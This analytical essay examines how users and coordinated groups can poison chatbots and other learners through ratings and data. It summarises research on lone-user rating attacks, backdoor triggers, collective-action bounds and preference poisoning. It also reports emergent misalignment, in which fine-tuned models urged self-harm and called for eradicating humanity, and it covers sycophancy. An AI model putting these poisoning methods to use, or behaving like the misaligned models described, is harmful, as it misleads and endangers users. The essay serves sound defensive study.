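A user's consent to training also matters to other people, because one user's influence can spread when a company reuses conversations. The clearest case is XiaoIce, which by May 2018 had stored more than 30 billion exchanges with users and drew 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. Replies that one user prompted could therefore reach others, as may also have happened with Tay.

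Microsoft removed personal information and inappropriate content from the stored exchanges, and kept only replies that fitted XiaoIce's persona. This should have stopped the more obvious problems, but a clingy or flattering reply could still have passed because the persona was affectionate.

The other companies have said less. Replika tells users that their feedback improves conversations for the whole community, which implies some shared learning, but it does not say how much one person's votes count. Mozilla's privacy review *Replika* notes that the company's privacy policy did not specify how much chat content the company used to train its models. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Character.AI, wrote that Character.AI users' interactions "are fed back into their underlying model" but gave no details.

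One user's preferences may be more likely to affect others if the company removes his companion's stored memories from the training data. Suppose a user has told his companion to scold him when he is lazy, and he likes the scolding. If the training example includes his stored request, the shared model can learn to scold people who ask for it. If the company removes the memories, perhaps to protect his privacy, the example shows only a scolding reply that a user liked, and the model may learn that people in general enjoy being scolded.

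Heavy users also supply more of the data. Chai's dataset included each conversation once for every reply the chatbot gave, so a conversation with 100 replies supplied ten times as many examples as one with 10. Unless a company corrects for this, its shared reward model will learn mostly from the people who talk longest. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who talked to the chatbot longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

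## How much one user can change a model that everyone shares

A lone user's ratings may seem lost among millions of others, but few of those may concern the same subject.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 3% of them rate one answer a week. That gives 30,000 ratings, of which perhaps 0.5%, or 150, concern one topic. Someone who adds 50 ratings on that topic supplies only 0.17% of the week's ratings but 25% of those on the topic. On a subject that nobody else asks about, such as an obscure company, the same person would supply all the ratings.

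With ten times as many users, there would be 1,500 other ratings on the topic, and the 50 hostile ratings would be only about 3% of the total. A larger service is therefore safer if one user's influence depends on their share of the ratings. If it depends on the number of hostile ratings, a larger service is not much safer, because submitting 50 ratings is no harder there.

### Rewarding what the model sometimes says

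Hillel and colleagues ran the main experiments with a lone user. In earlier studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen examples in the training data, the attacker could usually write both the question and the answer. Hillel and colleagues let the attacker only write prompts and rate answers, as an ordinary user would, so the model wrote every answer.

A rating helps the attacker most when the prompt resembles the question that other people will later ask, because the change is more likely to carry over. The model also has to give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, or training would have little left to reinforce. The researchers worded their prompts so that the model would split about evenly between the true and false answers. This method also worked on GPT‑5, a much stronger model, which gave the false answer 43% of the time,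 but they did not go on to train it.

The researchers trained Zephyr‑7B‑beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5‑7B, a model of similar size. They used KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Of the 2,000 examples in the main training set, 200 were hostile and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The researchers built the hostile examples to simulate a user's log, giving each false answer a thumbs-up and each true one a thumbs-down.

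In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. This rose to 65% when the hostile prompts also included the question the attacker was targeting. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably not have noticed the attack.

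A model that guessed between the two statements would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% result may mean that training removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it much of a preference for the falsehood. The result was clearer for false financial news, where the model chose the false headlines in 80.7% of cases, compared with 34% when the training data contained no hostile examples.

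Hillel and colleagues then varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary examples in the news test. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They concluded that success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples rather than their share.

### Open questions are harder to corrupt

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on sets of up to 5,000 examples of which 40% were hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The user in the worked example would need almost two years to submit 5,000 hostile ratings, and those ratings would make up half the data only if the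 service had very few users.

Much of this failure seems to arise because users can only supply prompts and ratings. In a separate experiment, the researchers placed false answers to the plain question directly in the training data. With only 200 such examples among 2,000, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. An ordinary user has to elicit the false answer with an artificial prompt, and the model may learn to give it mainly in response to such prompts. Hillel and colleagues think that enough hostile ratings would overcome this, but their one preliminary run is weak evidence.

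Insecure code was an exception. The researchers rewarded programs that connect to a server without a standard check of its identity. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, a single user may be able to change a model's habits more easily than its beliefs, and the results would be more relevant to steering values than the tests with invented animals suggest.

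The training method also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. They report 11% for the false claim in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers, though it is not entirely clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but either way 11% is far below the 51% to 65% they found with KTO. They tested DPO with only one dataset size and one share of hostile examples, so it is too early to call the method safe.

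### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training data comes from a larger study of a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers studying pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, had previously assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. One earlier study used 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of writing for a large model.

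Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, then checked whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

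They found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which is closer to how a chatbot learns from its users. In one experiment, they taught GPT‑3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger phrase. Between 50 and 90 hostile examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

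success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of hostile ones. With no hostile examples the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each hostile example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which moves the success rate towards 100%. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of hostile examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

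The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only for a given way of training. The number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A hundredfold change in the amount of data had a much smaller effect. Later training also weakened the backdoors. After GPT‑3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, training it on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%.

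The study covered only three triggered behaviours: gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining work, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The attacker also wrote the training examples, which an ordinary user who rates answers cannot do. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model sees almost no competing examples of what should follow it. As with a question about an invented animal, the attacker supplies nearly all the relevant data. The result can't be assumed to hold for a subject on which thousands of other people give honest ratings.

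### Why count can matter more than share

Each training example has a gradient, which determines how that example would change the model's parameters. Hostile examples that promote the same claim have similar gradients, so their effects add up. Ratings of recipes and holiday plans have gradients that are mostly unrelated to the claim. Some may push the model slightly towards the claim and others slightly away, but these effects largely cancel.

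A simplified calculation shows why adding unrelated data may not help. Suppose a developer trains once through n examples, k of them hostile, in batches of B. Each step moves the model by a learning rate η times the batch's average gradient. If every hostile example pushes one unit towards the false claim and the others have no effect on it, an average step moves the model ηk/n towards the claim. There are n/B steps, so:

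total push = (n/B) × (ηk/n) = ηk/B

The size of the dataset cancels out because extra clean data weakens each step's push but also adds steps. If the developer instead took a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size, the total push would be proportional to k/n, the hostile share. The main tests by Hillel and colleagues and the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues both used a single pass through the data, so in those experiments count should matter more than share. Real gradients also shrink as a model learns a claim, and later training can partly undo that learning.

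*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned data that uses a more exact account of when gradients align. Within one layer of a network, the similarity of two examples' gradients is the similarity of the model's representations of them multiplied by the similarity of the corrections they call for. Hostile examples that promote the same answer on one subject are similar in both respects, so their gradients align. A rating on an unrelated subject has a different representation, so it has little effect on that answer, whatever correction it calls for.

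Honest ratings on the same subject counteract false ones, but how strongly depends on the model's current predictions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that in a simplified form of DPO, reversing one preference label always shifts the gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An honest label and a false one push in opposite directions, and their strengths always add up to 1. If the model puts the probability that people prefer the true answer at 90%, an honest label pushes it towards the truth with a strength of 0.1, and a false label pushes it away with a strength of 0.9. At 50%, each pushes with a strength of 0.5.

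A model that already favours the truth therefore learns little from people who confirm it and a lot from someone who denies it. If the 150 honest and 50 hostile ratings in the worked example all compare the same two answers, and the model's estimate for the true answer is 90%, the hostile ratings push harder, by 45 to 15. The two sides balance when the estimate has fallen to 75%, the honest share of ratings on the topic.

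Even that much success by one user might hardly affect what the chatbot says. Under the same assumptions as the earlier DPO example, a majority of three to one becomes odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of the true answer. If only 25 people had rated the topic honestly, the attacker would have a majority of two to one, and the ideal model would favour the false answer by about 1,000 to 1. So under DPO, a lone user may have very little effect on a topic that many people rate but a large effect on one that few people rate. Yang, Xu and Lai's attacker changes labels that the developer has already stored, which takes more access than a user has, but the arithmetic is the same for a false label that a user submits.

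### Results that do not fit a simple rule

Some evidence suggests that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is hostile, rather than the number of hostile examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on backdoors planted through human feedback. An attack meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was hostile. The user in the worked example supplies far less, 0.17% of all ratings. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this stage of training did not vary the mixture of clean and hostile data. It is therefore unclear whether the attack needs 5% of the data to be hostile or only the number of hostile examples that 5% of that dataset contained.

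Share should also matter more when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general, because almost all clean data then works against the damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a controlled share ε of corrupted material and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative loss roughly followed a power law:

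loss of quality ≈ C × ε^a

Halder and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions the exponent a should be 2, so doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Each comparison held the total amount of text fixed, so the number of corrupted examples rose with their share, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Still, one person among a million users seems unlikely to noticeably lower a chatbot's overall quality by rating answers at random.

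In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, adding clean data made a backdoor stronger, which suggests that both rules are too simple. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3‑8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but models can pick up traits from each other's output even when the text has no apparent connection with the trait. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other prompts, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

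The clean lists probably helped the model link the odd behaviour to the name Michael. In the hostile data, the name always appeared with the number task, so the behaviour could have been linked to either. The clean lists contained the same task without the name, which separated the two. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

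Clarke and colleagues found that about 500 hostile lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to create a backdoor. This supports the idea of a minimum number, but the same share of hostile data could produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one. Adding clean data weakened the effect again once hostile examples were so scarce that an average batch contained fewer than one. A similar strengthening appeared with bird names taken from a nineteenth-century book rather than written by a model.

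Because the researchers used small models and chose the data, the experiments are weak evidence of how often this would happen with real users. They do show a weakness in one way of checking feedback. A developer who trained a test model only on a suspicious account's ratings might find no effect, even though the same ratings could have one when mixed with everyone else's.

### What deployed systems may do differently

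Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the attack by Hillel and colleagues, or a test of it on a commercial system. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. Their experiments are closest to a system that trains directly on users' ratings, and at least some companies do not train their models that way.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers chose not to use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They were worried about biases rather than attacks. Users often press thumbs-up when the chatbot is thanking them and saying goodbye, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to flatter. The developers instead used the predicted ratings as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. A hostile rating could then affect the chatbot only if it changed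 the predictions enough to alter the ranking. That probably weakens a lone attacker, but the developers did not measure by how much.

Some training uses no ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses a method in which a fixed rule, rather than a reward model, scores the model's answers. The rule might check whether a mathematical answer is correct. No outsider supplies preference labels, so a hostile rater has no labels to corrupt. Such rules are much harder to write for personal advice or political questions.

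A lone user is therefore most likely to succeed when the subject is neglected, the system trains directly on individual ratings, and the user wants the model to favour something it already does. A cap on each account's contributions would have to be strict to prevent this. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would have allowed every hostile example in the main experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

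## What a coordinated group can achieve

A group can get round most of the limits on a lone user. In the earlier example, one hostile user's 50 ratings on a topic were outnumbered by 150 honest ones. Six such users would submit 300 ratings, outnumbering the honest ones two to one, which is enough for the ideal model under direct preference optimisation to favour their answer heavily. If each account had a stricter cap, the group would just need more people.

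People who dislike a chatbot for different reasons push it in different directions, so numbers alone are not enough to steer it. A coordinated group agrees on a target, such as one answer it wants the model to favour. It can also agree on a signal, a feature that all its members put in their data so that the model links it to the target. And it can keep going after each update, in case later training undoes the change.

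### How large the group must be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group needs to be. In the paper's model, a firm trains a classifier on one example from each person. The group wants the classifier to give a chosen label to anything that contains a signal the group has picked. For instance, freelancers who want a hiring platform to label them software developers might all put the same unusual character in their résumés. In the most powerful version of the strategy, members also change the labels on their own examples to the chosen label.

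Three quantities determine what the group can be sure of:

- α is the group's share of all the people who supply data.
- ξ is the share of other people's data that already contains the signal, so a rare signal has a small ξ.
- Δ measures how strongly the other data pulls the other way. It is the largest gap, on examples with the signal, between the probability of the most common label and that of the target.

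If the classifier always picks the most common label for each input, then:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

Success means the probability that the classifier assigns the target label to a randomly chosen example once someone has added the signal to it. The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders per member. Multiplying it by ξ leaves only the outsiders whose data contains the signal, and multiplying by Δ accounts for how strongly they favour another label.

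Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés and 500 belong to the group, so α is 0.5%. The group's character appears in 0.1% of the other résumés, or about 100. Among those, 85% have the most common label and 5% have the target label, so Δ is 0.8. There are 199 outsiders per member, and 199 × 0.001 × 0.8 is about 0.16, so the group is guaranteed a success rate of at least 84%. To guarantee 90%, it would need about 794 members. If it chose a character that appears in 1% of other résumés, the formula would give a negative number, so the group would have no guarantee of success, though it might still succeed.

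Real classifiers make errors, and Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of these errors in a 2024 revision. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound that replaces Δ with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the size of the classifier's error. With ε = 5%, the guarantee in the example falls only from 84% to 82%.

The group must be far larger if its members cannot change their labels, because only those who already have the target label can usefully add the signal. If every kind of résumé has at least a 5% chance of having that label, the group in the example needs about 12% of the platform's users, instead of 0.5%, for the same guarantee.

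A group may instead want the classifier to ignore something, such as a demographic detail. This comes closer to changing how a system treats everybody, and it is harder. Let τ be the average amount by which knowing the detail changes the probability of a label. A group that relabels its own data as if the detail were unknown has this guarantee against an ideal classifier:

success ≥ 1 − 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × τ

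Even when τ is only 0.02, the group needs about 29% of the population to be sure of 90% success. It also has to know how labels depend on the rest of the data, which no member can see alone. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) examines how members can pool their data to estimate relationships like this.

### Tests on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each person's skills. They put a rare dash-like symbol after every 20 words in the group's résumés. Then they added the symbol to résumés the model had not seen and checked whether the model predicted the target skill.

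When members could change both text and label, the group reliably succeeded with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the target reliably appeared among the predicted skills but not as the model's top prediction. Giving some of the other résumés random labels weakened the competing evidence and made the group much better at controlling the top prediction.

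These results fit the theory well, except on group size. The symbol was unique to the group, so ξ was close to zero, and the bound implies that a single person could succeed. In practice the group needed dozens of résumés. The bound compares the group's data with everyone else's but doesn't account for how many examples a real model needs to learn a pattern. The test also covered only résumés with the symbol. A successful group could get the classification it wanted by adding the symbol, without necessarily changing how the classifier treated anyone else.

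Karan and colleagues used the same task to test what happens when members get their instructions wrong. With 0.5% of people taking part, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members used both the wrong symbol and a random label. Mistakes in the symbol alone did much less damage. A group of 0.25% in which 10% of members made both mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did, even though the smaller group had fewer members who followed the instructions correctly (0.225% of the population compared with 0.3%). The members who made both mistakes therefore lowered the group's success rather than just failing to add to it, probably because their symbols were similar enough to the correct one to weaken its link with the target.

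### Fans and playlists

A group of music fans has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't need to control labels. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they own. The recommender learns from playlists which songs tend to follow which, and the fans want it to suggest that song to other people.

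The song's position in a playlist matters a great deal because the recommender shows only its few best matches, so a song that is a weak match everywhere never appears. One strategy puts the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so one addition may be enough to get the new song recommended after it. The other strategy suits larger groups. It puts the new song just before songs that are popular among the group's playlists, which concentrates the effort on similar musical contexts.

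Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists, some of which fans had changed to promote a song. They measured amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the model newly recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans had changed.

| Share of playlists changed | After the rarest song | At a random position | Always in first position |
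|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | 0 |

Despite the high amplification at 0.02%, the model recommended the song for only about one playlist in 220. That could be valuable to an unknown artist, but it changes the service little. With 2% of playlists, the strategy based on popular songs reached an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly one playlist in five. Other songs lost few recommendations, and no particular artist lost much more than the rest.

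The fans in the table knew how common every song was in the training data, which real fans would not. Using public stream counts instead preserved over 85% of the amplification for a group with 1% of the playlists, but only about half for a group with 0.1%. The experiment also took place offline, so Deezer had no chance to respond. The results would be the same whether 200 fans had one playlist each or one person had all 200. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that individuals who control many playlists, or artists who are already popular, could use the same method.

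Real groups also have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile for a self-interested person only if:

success > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is in a person's own interest only if the group already succeeds 40% of the time. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which is impossible, so nobody joins out of self-interest. Freelancers can keep outsiders from benefiting by keeping their symbol secret, but every fan of an artist benefits from other fans' work. Fan campaigns therefore probably depend more on loyalty than on this kind of calculation.

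### Rivals and learners that resist

Other groups may want something different from the same system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to any number of groups. With an ideal classifier, each group's guarantee falls by its rivals' size relative to its own, multiplied by how often the rivals' data contains the group's signal. Groups with the same target do not count as rivals.

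If 250 other freelancers use the same character to promote a different skill, the guarantee for the 500 in the earlier example drops from 84% to about 34%. The 500 lose almost nothing if the rivals choose a clearly different character. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested such conflicts on résumés. According to Karan and colleagues' summary, two groups that used the same signal for different targets both did much worse, and in one case so did two groups with different symbols. A platform's users could therefore undermine one another even if the firm does nothing to defend itself.

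A firm can also make its learner harder to steer. In both the résumé and playlist experiments, groups had less influence when the model trained for less time. But shorter training also makes the model fit its data less closely, which usually makes it less useful. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a learner trained with differential privacy, which limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise. The noise can hide one person's contribution, but hundreds of similar contributions still add up. Differential privacy should therefore increase the number of people a group needs, but not stop it altogether.

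The signal may expose the group, because a developer who thinks to look can easily find a character that appears in 500 résumés and almost nowhere else. The group could choose a more common signal, but by the same formula it would then need more members.

### From classifiers to chatbots

No one seems to have published a test of a coordinated group steering a full-scale chatbot through ordinary ratings. The closest evidence is the preliminary run by Hillel and colleagues, in which 5,000 hostile examples put false claims into a minority of open answers. A hundred people could supply that many in a week by submitting 50 ratings each.

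This makes the attack more practical but does not show that it would work, because half of the training data in that run was hostile. On the service in the earlier example, 5,000 hostile ratings would be about 14% of the week's total. But if they were all on a topic with 150 honest ratings, they would be 97% of the ratings on that topic, and a filter that compares raters with one another might flag the honest raters as trolls.

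### Campaigns outside the laboratory

People already organise to influence algorithms, but there is little evidence on whether they succeed. ACA Workshop's *About the workshop* lists DoorDash couriers who withheld their labour to raise pay, and artists who posted "No AI Art" on the website DeviantArt. Karan (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives*, adds Taylor Swift fans promoting new versions of her songs, and people who publish flattering articles about themselves so that language models will associate their names with good things. Neither source measures whether these efforts worked.

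Campaigns of ratings and reviews are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a restaurant has 200 reviews that average 4.5 stars, and 50 protesters each give it one star. The average immediately falls to 3.8 just because the site recalculates it. Nobody can tell from the star rating whether a recommender has also learned to show the restaurant to fewer people. Tay repeating its users differs from Tay learning from them in the same way.

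In 2026 a more ambitious movement set out to spoil the data that AI companies collect from the web. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January whose organisers ask website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an insider told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies. A Reddit group on data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

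The reported successes are much smaller than the movement's aims. In one, reported by AdNews, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews presented an invented cat in a top hat as a Cantonese speaker. Both products summarise search results, so they were probably repeating pages they had just retrieved, which could happen without any change to the models. Wilkowski accepts that such manipulation often works but doubts that it is resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

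Supporters can point to the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents planted a response to only one trigger phrase. *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, an article from The Conversation reposted on SoylentNews, goes well beyond this evidence when it claims that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the output of models of any size.

The movement has a much harder goal, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as feeding future models bad material until they become less useful. This loses most of the advantages of coordination because assorted falsehoods and bugs have no common target. For general damage, the corrupted share of the text probably matters most, and a few thousand websites are likely to supply only a tiny share. Participants would probably have more effect if they all planted the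 same programming flaw, since Hillel and colleagues found insecure code easier to teach than false facts. But developers could also find and remove a single repeated flaw more easily.

### Where the theory stops

All of these bounds assume that the firm trains on whatever data it receives. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that users may have no control over the platform's training, and proposes that they instead alter what they submit to the finished model. A chatbot's developer may also discard suspicious ratings, weigh the rest against other rewards, or reject the new version after testing it, and the bounds account for none of these steps. They also treat a group's members as a random sample of users, but real campaigners often resemble one another in ways a filter could detect.

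Most of the experiments also have a narrow target, such as a label for résumés with an odd symbol or a place for one song in a list. Someone who wants to change how a chatbot gives personal advice cannot rely on a rare signal, because the change has to apply to questions that ordinary people ask. Treating advice as a simple choice between labels gives a rough estimate of how large a group this would take. Suppose 10% of other people's data concerns this kind of advice, and the group's preferred answer trails the most popular one by 20 percentage points. The group would need about 17% of all users to be sure of 90% success. If its answer trailed by only two points, about 2% would be enough. A small group therefore has the best chance of changing a system's general conduct on questions where everyone else is almost evenly divided.

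## How steering a system's values differs from ordinary data poisoning

The groups in the résumé and playlist experiments wanted a system to output one label or recommend one song. Changing how a chatbot treats people in general is a different aim, which the usual categories of data poisoning only partly cover. A developer who checks only for ordinary poisoning could therefore miss attempts to do this.

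### The standard kinds of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a widely used taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage and describes three main ways to do it through data. Suppose the target is a chatbot that people consult about renting a home.

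An availability attack makes a model worse at almost everything, so that people cannot rely on it. In an early example, researchers sent a spam filter junk emails full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block real messages. Under such an attack, the renting chatbot would give muddled answers to most questions.

Targeted poisoning changes a few chosen answers. The chatbot might tell tenants in one city the wrong notice period and get everything else right. A variant called subpopulation poisoning affects a whole class of similar inputs, such as every question from a student.

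Backdoor poisoning ties the planted behaviour to a trigger, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chatbot might recommend signing any lease that includes a particular phrase.

Value-level steering changes how a system ranks outcomes or treats people across many situations. The renting chatbot might come to favour landlords when it explains a lease, drafts a complaint or discusses rent control, and in situations the attacker never thought of. This can also happen without an attacker, as when GPT‑4o became more sycophantic.

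To show that a model's values have changed, a tester has to rule out several other explanations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark for a closely related problem, and their method works here too. They ask the model questions outside the subject of its training data, before and after training. They also train a control model on the same questions with unobjectionable answers, and check separately whether the model has simply become less capable. For each kind of bad behaviour they calculate:

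shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time before training and 28% afterwards, the shift is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. A change in values should also move answers in a consistent direction, whereas Tay's remarks contradicted each other.

The table compares the four aims. The entries are tendencies, and there are exceptions to most of them.

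| | Degrading the model | Forcing one error | Planting a backdoor | Steering values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | General quality | A few answers | Behaviour after a trigger | What the model favours |
| Is there a correct answer to check against? | Usually | Usually | Usually, if the tester knows the trigger | Often not |
| How far does it spread? | Almost everywhere | To the chosen questions | To inputs with the trigger | To many subjects, unevenly |
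| Do single examples look wrong? | Often | Often, to an expert | Sometimes | Often not |
| How can a developer undo it? | Remove bad data and retrain | Teach the right answer | Find the trigger and train against it | Retrain broadly or restore an earlier version |

### Planting a name or eroding a quality

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared two changes an attacker might make to a model through preference labels. One made the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump, and the other made its answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers trained 22 open models with DPO, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

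To plant a name, they altered 3% of the preference data. They had another language model work the name into answers that people had preferred, and they added the trigger "What do you think?" to the questions. To weaken a quality, they added the same trigger to 5% of the examples in a different dataset and swapped the labels, so that the answer with less of that quality became the preferred one.

Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. The effect also depended on the name. In Llama‑3‑8B, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 86 points for Trump but only 6 points for Tesla.

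When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by an average of about 43 points across the 22 models, compared with 12 for truthfulness and 5 for honesty. One possible reason helpfulness was easier to reduce is that unhelpful answers share an obvious feature, such as being short or vague, while dishonest answers have less in common for a model to learn.

The two tests also show that an attack's effect is harder to measure when there is no correct answer. Anyone can count how often a model says "Tesla", but to measure helpfulness, Fu and colleagues had to rely on a separate reward model, whose scores reflect what its own training data treated as helpful. Scores for different qualities may not be comparable either, so the gap between 43 and 5 is only a rough guide.

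Both attacks used a trigger, and without it the models mostly scored within about 2% of unpoisoned ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preference labels can change a model's values when the trigger is present, but it provides little evidence about whether they can change them for all users.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

The best evidence for a general change comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT‑4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues report that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

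*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found that models trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause the effect, and that it was strongest in GPT‑4o and the open programming model Qwen2.5‑Coder‑32B.

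The control with the security course used nearly identical code but changed the apparent intention behind it. A model that had only learned to write bad code should have behaved the same way in both cases.

Later studies have reproduced the effect, but its size depends heavily on the model and the training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama‑3.3‑70B from zero to 40.7%. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and its educational version in Qwen2.5‑14B. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

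Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The control models barely changed. The average shifts for four of the models show how much susceptibility varied:

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral‑3‑14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama‑3.3‑70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
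| Gemma‑4‑31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8‑27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Some of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability, since it also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests. The deception figures should be read carefully because most models already deceived often before training. If a model started at 60%, a shift of 0.425 would raise its rate to 77%.

The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but the result for Qwen3.8‑27B may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, which, because of this model's unusual design, left one of its main pathways for combining information untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

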